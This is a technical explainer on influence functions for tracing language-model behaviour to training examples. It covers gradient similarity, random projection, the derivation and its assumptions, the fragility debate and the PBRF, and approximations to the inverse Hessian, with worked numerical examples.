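# Influence functions for tracing a language model's behaviour to its training examples: gradient cosine similarity, random projection and their limits

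## Background: asking which training examples produced a behaviour

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers fit it to a very large body of text instead of writing its rules by hand. Most of what it does afterwards goes back in some way to that text, whether it completes a sentence with the right country or answers a question about shutting it down with a refusal. Influence functions are used to find which parts of the text mattered for a behaviour. They estimate, without retraining the model, how the behaviour would change if the model had trained without a particular example, or with an extra copy of it.

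### How a model learns from one example

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a fixed calculation that contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Given the text "Carleton College is located in the following country:", a model with 8 billion parameters uses them and the text's tokens to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

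Suppose the probability of "USA" is 0.25. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. The loss of a whole example is the sum of its tokens' losses, so the lower the loss, the higher the probability of the passage.

Training lowers a model's loss by making many small changes to its parameters. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A per-example gradient is the gradient of a single example's loss. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Each training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples and subtracts a small multiple of the average from the parameters: θ_new = θ − η·g, where θ is the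 list of parameters, g is the averaged gradient and η is the learning rate. Most real training programs also rescale each entry of g by its usual size. Training takes many thousands of these steps, and a copy of the parameters saved along the way or at the end is called a checkpoint.

Developers usually train in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on general text. Fine-tuning then continues training from a pretrained checkpoint on a much smaller collection, such as questions with good answers. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, continuing on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, then training it on long documents, and finally fine-tuning it for step-by-step reasoning. They released the data and the intermediate checkpoints. Few developers do this, and without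 the data an outsider has no training examples to score.

### The counterfactual and its price

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if a given training point had been missing. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, asked instead about the effect of adding a sequence to the training set. For a small enough change, the two effects are equal in size and opposite in sign, so one number can describe both.

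A researcher usually specifies the behaviour with a query, which is a prompt together with a completion, such as the Carleton College sentence with "USA" at the end. The researcher then picks a target quantity, a number computed from the model that measures the behaviour. This is most often the log-probability of the completion, which is the query's loss with the sign reversed. A candidate example is any text whose effect on the target quantity the researcher wants to know, whether or not the model has trained on it. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the target quantity of a model retrained without that example, minus the target quantity of the original model.

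Retraining a model once without a given example measures that example's leave-one-out effect directly, but doing this for every example in a corpus is impractical. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the fine-tuned checkpoint, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and they put the cost at $2.75 million. English C4, a public collection of web text more than thirty times smaller than their pretraining data, contains 365 million examples. Retraining once for each of those examples would cost about a quadrillion dollars at that price and take the same cluster 56 million years. Commercial models are even more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

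Retraining once without each example would also not measure its effect reliably. The starting values of the parameters and the order of the batches are random, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. That variation can easily hide the effect of removing one passage among hundreds of millions. A careful experimenter would have to retrain several times per example and average the results. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, count this sensitivity among the reasons to doubt the leave-one-out effect even as an ideal.

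### From robust statistics to language models

Statisticians studied a simpler version of this problem long before. The mean and median of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 are both 5. Adding the value 1,000 raises the mean to about 171 but the median only to 5.5. Robust statistics studies how much a few unusual data points can change a result. Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) gave the field a general method, which treats a statistic as a function of the data and takes its first derivative. Koh and Liang brought this method into deep learning by treating the full set of trained parameters as the statistic and taking the derivative with respect to the weight of one training example. They used it to debug models, find errors in datasets, and construct training images with invisible alterations that changed a model's predictions. The calculation needs second derivatives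 of the loss, which require far more computation as models grow, and by 2023 the largest model anyone had studied this way had 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, then used an approximation that needs less computation to reach 52 billion parameters. This was the first application to large language models, but they could search only a fraction of the pretraining text. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), scored every example in English C4 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

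### Comparing two gradients

All of these methods compare gradients using simple geometry. The dot product of two lists with the same number of entries is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For q = (3, 4) and a = (4, 3), it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. If a list is pictured as an arrow, the arrow's length is the square root of the list's dot product with itself, so q and a both have length 5. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which here is 24 / (5×5) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

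The two measures can rank two arrows differently as matches for q. Take b = (24, −10), which has length 26. Its dot product with q is 72 − 40 = 32, higher than a's, but its cosine is only 32 / (5×26), or about 0.25. b has a high dot product because it is long, though it points in a rather different direction from q. The arithmetic is the same for gradients, which have billions of entries instead of two.

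Let q be the gradient of the query's loss and a the gradient of a candidate example's loss. A training step on the candidate subtracts η·a from the parameters, which changes the query's loss by roughly −η times the dot product of q and a. With η = 0.01, this change is −0.24. The loss on the query falls, and the log-probability of its completion rises by the same amount. The influence score is the estimated effect of a candidate on the target quantity. In this report, a positive score means that training on the example makes the behaviour more likely. Removing such an example should make the behaviour less likely, so its leave-one-out effect is negative. The sign convention differs between papers. Koh and Liang's score is the change in the loss on a test point when an example gains weight, so a helpful example gets a negative score. Sindlinger and colleagues use the opposite sign, as this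 report does.

### Four steps from query to ranked list

In practice, the method of Chang and colleagues, which they call TrackStar, runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the query. The program runs the prompt and completion through the finished model and takes the gradient of the loss, counting only the tokens of the completion.
2. Compute the gradient of every candidate example in the same way, this time counting all its tokens. For English C4 that means 365 million gradients.
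3. Correct and compress. Some entries are large in nearly every gradient and would swamp the comparison, so the program scales them down, using estimates of how sharply the loss curves in each direction. It also multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it from billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving dot products. Finally it scales each result to length one.
4. Rank. The program takes the dot product of the query's short vector with each candidate's and sorts the candidates by score. Since all the vectors have length one, these dot products are cosines.

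The candidates' vectors do not depend on the query, so the program can store them and reuse them for every later query. In *Bergson*, an open-source library by Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), one command builds an index of compressed gradients and a second searches it, with an option to scale gradients to unit length. Grosse and colleagues instead applied the curvature correction once, to the query's gradient alone, and compared the result with candidate gradients that they did not store. This avoids compressing the candidate gradients, but each new batch of queries requires another pass through the training text.

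### Two ways to check a score

A program that scores training examples by their influence always returns a ranked list, even when the scores are worthless. The obvious way to test the scores is to read the top-ranked examples. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) say this can be a useful sanity check but is subjective and often unreliable, because a passage that looks relevant may have had no effect on the model. Two numerical checks have become common.

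Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch score because retraining was infeasible for them. They start from the final checkpoint, take one more training step on a single retrieved example with the original training settings, and measure how much the probability of the query's completion changes. They average this change over the ten highest-ranking examples for each query and then over all queries. Later papers vary the procedure. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for instance, takes a single step on a batch of the top 128 examples and records the change in log-probability. A high tail-patch score shows that training on the top-ranked examples makes the finished model more likely to produce the completion, but it cannot show that the model originally learned the behaviour from them. The score also does not account for influential examples that the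 ranking missed.

To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), Park and colleagues draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, and train a new model on each. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples to predict how strongly the model trained on it will show the behaviour. They then measure the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 1 if the predictions put the models in exactly the right order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The LDS is the average of this correlation over all queries.

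The LDS tests the counterfactual directly, but it requires many training runs. With a hundred subsets, each half the size of the training set, and five runs per subset to average out chance, it takes 500 runs. At the scale of Olmo 3, that would cost about $700 million. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) note in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that this expense limits the LDS to small models, and they show that chance distorts it even there. For a small image classifier, the variance between reruns on the same subset was typically 3.4 times the variance between subsets. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the ratio was about 0.4. This noise pulls the correlation towards zero, so a low LDS can mean either a poor attribution method or too few reruns. By estimating the noise and correcting for it, Vary and colleagues matched the usual five-run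 score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

The LDS also has a limitation that more reruns cannot fix. Its predictions are sums of individual scores, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that such sums can discard joint effects. For example, if two passages change the model only when both are present, adding their separate scores cannot capture that effect.

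In *LoRIF* (2026), methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, and the relationship was almost linear, except for a method that compares the model's internal representations of the texts instead of gradients. On that basis, the paper recommends using the tail-patch score in place of the LDS for frontier models, where nobody can compute the LDS. But the agreement could only be measured on models small enough to retrain many times, so applying it to the largest models is an extrapolation.

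## The influence function: from reweighting an example to a formula

The scores that these checks test come from a short calculus derivation. An example is either in the training set or not, but taking a derivative requires a quantity that can change gradually, so the derivation gives the example an adjustable weight. Koh and Liang took this idea from the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, whose 1980 paper on the subject dealt with 24 data points and 10 parameters.

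### Deriving the formula

Suppose a model has trained on n examples. Let L(z, θ) be the loss of example z when the parameters are θ, and let R(θ) be the average of the n losses. Assume for now that training has found the parameters that make R as small as possible. Now add the loss of one example z, multiplied by a small number ε, and minimise the sum:

R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ)

The best parameters now depend on ε, so we write them as θ(ε). At ε = 0 they are the parameters of the trained model. Each training example has weight 1/n in the average, so ε = −1/n cancels the weight of z and gives the model trained without it. ε = +1/n gives the model trained with one more copy of z. We will derive how fast θ(ε) changes with ε at ε = 0.

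1. At a minimum the gradient is zero. Write g for the gradient of R and a for the gradient of z's loss. Then g(θ(ε)) + ε·a(θ(ε)) = 0 for every ε.
2. Differentiate this condition with respect to ε. The left side is always zero, so its derivative is zero too. The term g changes because the parameters move, at the rate H·dθ/dε. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which gives the change in each entry of the gradient per unit change in each parameter. The term ε·a changes at the rate a, because its weight grows, plus ε times the change in a itself. At ε = 0 that last part disappears, which leaves H·dθ/dε + a = 0.
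3. Solve for the change in the parameters: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹a, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.
4. Apply the chain rule. The target quantity changes at a rate equal to the dot product of its own gradient with dθ/dε. If the target quantity is the log-probability of the query's completion, its gradient is −q, where q is the gradient of the query's loss. The two minus signs cancel, and the influence score is q·(H⁻¹a).

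Multiplying the score by −1/n gives the predicted leave-one-out effect.

The candidate's gradient a gives the direction and strength of the example's push on the parameters. In logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, this push is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, so examples the model fits badly have more influence. The query's gradient q determines which parameter changes affect the behaviour.

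The inverse Hessian converts a push on the parameters into a movement. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A push of size 1 then moves the parameters by 0.1 in the steep direction and by 10 in the shallow one, where the losses of the other examples rise more slowly. Koh and Liang tested the effect of omitting this factor on a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, every 7 in the training set then appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the dot product of two images. With the inverse Hessian included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

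If H is the identity matrix, the score is the dot product q·a, which describes the effect of one small training step. The full formula instead estimates where the parameters would settle if training continued to a new minimum.

### A model with one parameter

A model with a single parameter, the number θ, shows how accurate the estimate is. Its loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean of the data, so a model trained on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 learns θ = 4. The gradient of each point's loss is θ − x and the second derivative is 1, so H = 1.

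The gradient for the 10 at θ = 4 is −6, so the formula gives dθ/dε = 6. Removing the 10 means setting ε = −1/5, so the predicted change in θ is −1.2. The true change is −1.5, because the mean of the remaining 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5. The same calculation works for adding the 10 to a model that has never trained on it, or for adding a second 10.

| Change | Starting θ | Gradient of the 10 | ε | Predicted | True |
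|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10 from 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 4 | −6 | −1/5 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Add 10 to 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | −7.5 | +1/4 | +1.875 | +1.5 |
| Add a second 10 to 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 4 | −6 | +1/5 | +1.2 | +1.0 |

The predictions all miss because the formula leaves out the 10's effect on the curvature. The 10 pulls θ upwards, but its loss also adds curvature, which limits how far θ moves. Removing the 10 takes away a fifth of the curvature, so θ moves further than predicted. Adding it to the other four points increases the curvature by a quarter, so θ moves less than predicted. Step 2 loses this effect by setting ε to zero, which drops the change in a. Koh and Liang's derivation still has the term one line before the end, where the change in the parameters is −(H + ε·H_z)⁻¹(ε·a) and H_z is the Hessian of the example's own loss. Keeping H_z turns −1.2 into −1.2/0.8 = −1.5 and +1.875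 into 1.875/1.25 = +1.5, which are exactly right.

The estimated effect of adding an example differs from that of removing it because the two estimates start from different models. A model that has trained on the 10 has already moved towards it, so the gradient of the 10 is smaller than in one that has not. If a language model has memorised a passage, the gradient of that passage's loss is close to zero, so the formula predicts that removing the passage would change almost nothing, even if the model could then no longer recite it.

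For larger models, the size of the error depends on how much of the curvature comes from a single example. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) trained logistic regression classifiers on five datasets of images, text and audio, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and retrained. The standard formula usually underestimated the effect of the removal. They corrected it by dividing each example's estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, roughly its share of the curvature in its own direction. In the example of the mean, h is 1/5, and the corrected estimate is again −1.5. The corrected estimates for the classifiers were close to the true changes. The correction made little difference when there were many more examples than parameters, or when a strong penalty kept the parameters small. Language models have billions of parameters, so the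 error could be large for them, though the damping that practitioners add to the Hessian should reduce it.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) also proves how the error scales for logistic regression on random data with n examples and d parameters. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average error when one random example is removed scales as d^1.5/n² for the standard formula, and as d/n² if the Hessian is updated for the removal. The proof requires d to be much smaller than the square root of n, a condition no large language model comes close to meeting.

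### Three assumptions that language models break

The derivation assumes that the parameters are at a true minimum of the training loss, that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, and that the change is small. Language models violate all three assumptions, but the formula works well where they hold. Koh and Liang tested it on a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, and its predictions closely matched the results of retraining.

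Developers usually stop pretraining when they have used up the planned data or computation, while the training loss is still falling, so its gradient is not zero. Suppose the one-parameter model had stopped at 3.5 instead of reaching 4. Retraining it from there without the 10 would take it to 2.5. This change of −1 is the sum of +0.5 from finishing the training and −1.5 from removing the 10. Koh and Liang show that a similar split holds more generally near a minimum. A step towards the new minimum is roughly the sum of a movement that is the same for every candidate and the change that the influence function estimates. The shared movement does not affect the ranking of candidates, but it does affect any comparison with a retrained model. The problem is worse for a fine-tuned model, because its last stage of training did not minimise the pretraining loss at all.

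The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Neural networks have many directions in which the loss is flat. In some common designs, for instance, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. A flat direction has an eigenvalue of zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. A model that has not finished training can also have negative eigenvalues, where the loss curves downwards, and these reverse the predicted movement. Flat directions also let many sets of parameters minimise the loss equally well, so there is no single model "retrained without z" for the formula to predict. Grosse and colleagues treat this as a conceptual problem with the classical formula, separate from the difficulty of computing it.

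The assumption of a small change looks safest, because removing one document from hundreds of millions barely changes the average loss. It is much less safe when a researcher removes many documents at once, such as every passage about one company, because this may change the curvature. It can also fail for a single document that supplies much of the curvature in some direction, as the 10 does in the small example.

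The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. For the loss that language models use, G has no negative eigenvalues. Adding λI, where the damping λ is a small positive number, raises every eigenvalue by λ, so all of them are positive. Inverting this matrix for a model with billions of parameters requires further approximations.

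Damping also changes the prediction. With λ = 0.25, the predicted effect of removing the 10 shrinks from −1.2 to −0.96, which is the estimate for a model retrained with a penalty on moving away from θ = 4. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore list the standard repairs among the reasons the scores may not match the leave-one-out effect.

The repaired formula did well in an early test. Koh and Liang trained a small image classifier with 2,616 parameters for 500,000 steps. It had not converged, and some of its Hessian's eigenvalues were not positive, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. They measured the actual changes by removing an image and continuing training from the trained parameters, rather than retraining from scratch.

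### The finding that influence functions are fragile

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether this success extended to other networks. They first used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to allow an exact inverse of the Hessian. They removed influential examples one at a time, continued training from the final parameters, and compared the predicted and actual changes in the loss on one test flower. For a network with five hidden units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also lower for deeper networks.

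Larger image classifiers showed a similar but less regular pattern. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. The small network's correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Weight decay did not always help. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

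On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted that retraining gave a reliable answer at this scale. When they trained the original model for two more passes over all the photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A shift of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

Later work weakened some of these results. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiments 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They point out that the original paper reported no significance tests. They did confirm a sharp drop in accuracy for larger networks on bigger datasets, but suspect the retraining procedure partly caused it. In one MNIST network, the test loss jumped during retraining, which suggests that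 the model had left the minimum where they had computed the scores.

### A different question that the formula answers well

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced where the disagreement comes from. They moved from full retraining to the influence formula in five stages, changing one thing at a time, and measured how much each change altered the model's outputs on the training data. The table gives their results for a small two-layer Transformer language model trained for ten passes over newspaper text.

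| Source of disagreement | What changes at this stage | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters, not from the original random ones | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Damping adds a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | A new loss, which the current model already minimises, replaces the training loss | 61.7 |
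| Linearisation error | A straight-line estimate replaces the actual minimisation | 5.0 |
| Solver error | An approximate method inverts the curvature matrix | 3.3 |

Only linearisation and the solver introduce error into the calculation itself. The other three gaps arise because the formula and leave-one-out retraining measure different quantities. For logistic regression, all five gaps were zero to three decimal places. The two calculation errors made up about 5% of the total gap for the Transformer, compared with less than 1% for the convolutional image classifiers, so the formula was less exact for the only language model in the study.

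The sizes of the gaps also depend on how the model trains. In a digit classifier, stronger weight decay reduced the overall disagreement, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. More damping made the calculation more accurate but widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the training data sharply increased the linearisation error.

If retraining starts from the current parameters, includes the damping penalty and uses the new loss, it produces what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θₛ be the parameters at which training stopped, and let f(θ, xᵢ) be the model's outputs on training example i. The PBRF gives, for each ε, the parameters θ that minimise

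(1/n)·Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) + ε·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θₛ‖²

The last term is the penalty on moving away from θₛ, and the middle term changes the weight of example z, as before. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from their current values:

Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ)·(y − yₛ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss of example i as a function of the outputs y, and yₛ is the current outputs. The formula takes the loss at y and subtracts the value at y of the tangent to the loss curve at yₛ. It is zero when the outputs have not changed and is never negative. For the squared error in the mean example, it is ½(y − yₛ)², which does not depend on the original data point. For a language model, minimising D amounts to training on the same text with the model's own current probabilities as the targets instead of the actual next tokens. The current model is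 therefore already at a minimum when ε = 0, even if its original training was unfinished.

The PBRF measures how the probability of the query's completion changes if someone adjusts the finished model to fit passage z slightly worse, while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training text close to what they are now. Differentiating the condition for the minimum that defines this adjustment gives the damped formula, dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹a. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats the formula as the exact influence on the PBRF, and Grosse and colleagues adopted the same interpretation and the same matrix for large language models.

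Without damping, the PBRF for the one-parameter model that stopped at 3.5 moves by −1.625 when the 10's weight drops to zero, and the influence formula predicts −1.3. Continued training without the 10 moves the model by only −1, because it also finishes the original training.

Bae and colleagues then tested the formula on five image classifiers trained on MNIST digits. They removed 20 randomly chosen examples one at a time and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes. For a simple fully connected network, the correlation was −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with continued training, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81, respectively. The rank correlation with the PBRF varied more, from 0.52 to 0.99 across the five networks.

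### How much of the fragility remains

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile, because they accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF. The high correlations with the PBRF support this conclusion less than they seem to, because the formula is the slope of the PBRF by construction. A good match shows only that the straight-line estimate and the solver work well. It cannot show that the PBRF measures what a researcher wants to know.

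Another experiment in the same paper is a better reply. The researchers continued training the finished model twice, once on all the data and once without a given example, and took the difference between the results. This cancels most of the effect of longer training. On four datasets, the formula's correlation with continued training rose from 0.24 to 0.52, from 0.44 to 0.92, from 0.21 to 0.73 and from 0.05 to 0.69. Basu and colleagues had measured the effect of removal with a single continued run, so some of the fragility they found probably came from extra training. This explanation fits their ImageNet result well but their Iris results less well, since they had trained the Iris networks to convergence before removing anything.

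The formula still fails for retraining from scratch. In the MNIST tests of Bae and colleagues, its rank correlation with the results of retraining was between −0.08 and 0.12, lower than most of the correlations Basu and colleagues reported. But the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Basu and colleagues mostly tested the examples with the highest scores. Their correlations also dropped when they tested examples with middling scores. Randomly chosen examples usually have very small effects, which the variation between training runs can hide.

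Some uses of influence scores do not require an accurate prediction of retraining. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the digits in a training set and ranked every digit by its estimated influence on its own loss. Checking the top fifth of the PBRF ranking found more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did similarly well. This is good evidence that the scores can help to clean a dataset, but weak evidence that they can trace a behaviour to its sources, because the test used only each example's influence on itself.

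The PBRF is a reasonable guide to how a finished model would respond to a small adjustment. A researcher tracing a behaviour's origin must also assume that an example's effect near the final parameters resembles its effect earlier in training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the original formula as performing poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the formula's unrealistic assumptions.

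In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues defend the formula in a different way that keeps the link to retraining. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of a training run. They prove that its result approaches the influence formula as training continues, apart from movement in flat directions, and the proof does not need the loss to have a single minimum. They argue that the formula helps predict how the range of models produced by random training would shift, even when it fails to predict one particular retrained model. The proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, that the model approaches a local minimum, and that the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions there. Language-model pretraining usually stops before it reaches such a minimum.

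## The curvature term: approximating the inverse Hessian

Ordinary training software can compute the two gradients in the influence formula, but nobody can exactly compute the inverse Hessian between them for a large language model. Practical methods replace it with a simpler matrix, and the choice of matrix can change which examples rank as most influential.

### Why a steep direction counts for less

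For example, a model might have two parameters and a training loss whose curvature is 1 along the first parameter and 100 along the second. The gradient of the query's loss is (1, 1). Candidate u has the gradient (1, 0) and candidate w has (0, 2). The two parameters do not interact, so multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian divides each entry by the curvature along that parameter.

| Candidate | Gradient | Dot product with the query | Score with the inverse Hessian |
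|---|---|---|---|
| u | (1, 0) | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| w | (0, 2) | 2 | 2/100 = 0.02 |

Candidate w has a large gradient along the second parameter, but the losses of the other examples rise steeply in that direction, so the parameter moves by only 0.02 per unit of weight on w. Candidate u has a gradient half as large, along the first parameter, and moves that parameter by 1 per unit of weight. The query is equally sensitive to both parameters, so u has fifty times the influence of w, even though the dot product ranks w first.

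### Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries, which would fill 256 million one-terabyte drives at four bytes each. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) points out that storage grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 16 million years to invert this one.

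Most methods first replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which is the same size but easier to work with. The Hessian is the sum of G and a remainder R. G is the average of JᵀH_yJ over the training examples, where J contains the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, and H_y contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. R contains the curvature of the outputs themselves, weighted by how strongly the loss depends on each one. According to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), R is small if the model predicts its training examples almost perfectly, or if the network is so wide that its outputs change almost linearly with the parameters. Otherwise, dropping R loses some information about the curvature.

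For language models, G equals the Fisher information matrix, which can be estimated without second derivatives. A program runs the model on training text but samples each next token from the model's probabilities instead of taking it from the text. It then computes the gradient g of the loss on the sampled tokens and averages ggᵀ, the matrix of products of every pair of entries in g. The curvature in any direction is therefore the average squared gradient in that direction. Ordinary text produces large gradients in high-curvature directions, so sharing such a direction with the query does little to distinguish a candidate from the rest of the training set.

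Some programs use the tokens that follow in the text instead of sampling tokens from the model. This gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which can be quite different from the true Fisher matrix. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts that the next token is "USA" with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). When this probability is 0.9, the second derivative of the loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The gradient is −0.1 if the token is "USA" and 0.9 if it is not, so the true Fisher value is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, which is also 0.09. But if "USA" follows every time in the training text, the empirical value is 0.01, and if it follows half the time, the empirical value is 0.41. The two matrices agree when the model's probabilities match the data.

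*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, uses the empirical version. It argues that the difference is unimportant because it uses only the ranking of the training sentences, not the size of their scores. This defence is weak on its own, because errors in the curvature can also change a ranking, as u and w show.

### Damping can reverse a ranking

With damping λ, the scores of u and w in the two-parameter example become 1/(1 + λ) and 2/(100 + λ). With λ = 1, u still scores far higher, at 0.5 against 0.02. At λ = 98 the two scores are equal, and with more damping w ranks first, as it does with the plain dot product. The damping therefore determines how much the curvature affects the ranking.

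Grosse and colleagues set the damping term λ separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add only as much damping as the model's weight decay implies, then use a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the directions with an eigenvalue of zero. They do this because rounding errors can turn a zero into a tiny number such as 10⁻⁸, whose inverse, 100 million, would outweigh every other direction.

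### Iterative solvers

The formula does not need the whole inverse, only its product with one vector, the query's gradient q. Software can multiply G + λI by a vector without storing the matrix, at a cost similar to that of computing a gradient. An iterative solver starts with a guess r and repeats the step

r ← r − α·((G + λI)r − q)

until r stops changing. At that point (G + λI)r = q, so r is the product that the formula needs. The step size α has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress slow in the shallow ones.

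In the two-parameter example without damping, the correct r is (1, 0.01). If the solver starts from zero with α = 0.01, the second entry is correct after one step, but the first is only 0.63 after 100 steps and takes 459 to reach 0.99. The eigenvalues of a real network cover a much wider range. Koh and Liang used a solver called LiSSA, which estimates the curvature from a random batch of examples at each step. It can need thousands of steps and must be rerun for every query. Conjugate gradients, a standard solver for large problems like this, works poorly with random batches.

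Stopping the solver early saves time but changes the answer. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show that stopping after J steps has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, which reduces the contribution of the shallow directions most. They tested whether these directions matter on image classifiers trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Keeping only the steep directions sharply lowered the linear datamodeling score (LDS). As the solver ran, the LDS kept rising with progress in the shallow directions, even after the steep ones had converged.

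*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), however, cites earlier experiments in which more damping (stronger regularisation) brought the scores closer to the actual effects of removing data. The best setting depends on the model, and the direct way to find it is to retrain many times, which influence functions are meant to avoid.

### Diagonal and compressed matrices

A diagonal matrix keeps one curvature value for each parameter and ignores interactions between parameters. Developers can estimate these values with almost no extra computation, because Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient to set its step sizes. Adafactor keeps a more compact version of the same information. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) reused Adam's averages in five applications of the Fisher diagonal, where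 the averages performed about as well as a diagonal computed separately. Dividing both the query's and the candidate's gradients by the square roots of these averages divides each term of their dot product by the estimated curvature.

A diagonal approximation fails when parameters interact. Suppose two parameters each have a curvature of 1, and the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are 0.9. The curvature is 1.9 in the direction that increases both parameters equally, but only 0.1 in the direction that increases one and decreases the other by the same amount. A diagonal matrix gives a curvature of 1 in both directions.

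The methods TRAK (Park and colleagues) and TrackStar (Chang and colleagues) keep some of the interactions by compressing the gradients, then building the curvature matrix from outer products of the compressed gradients. For compressed gradients with 65,536 entries, this matrix has at most 4.3 billion entries instead of 64 quintillion. However, inverting a compressed matrix is not the same as compressing the inverse. Averaging the outer products of a few full-length gradients would not work as well. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) notes that a small collection of gradients spans only a negligible part of the full parameter space, so it contains no information about the curvature elsewhere.

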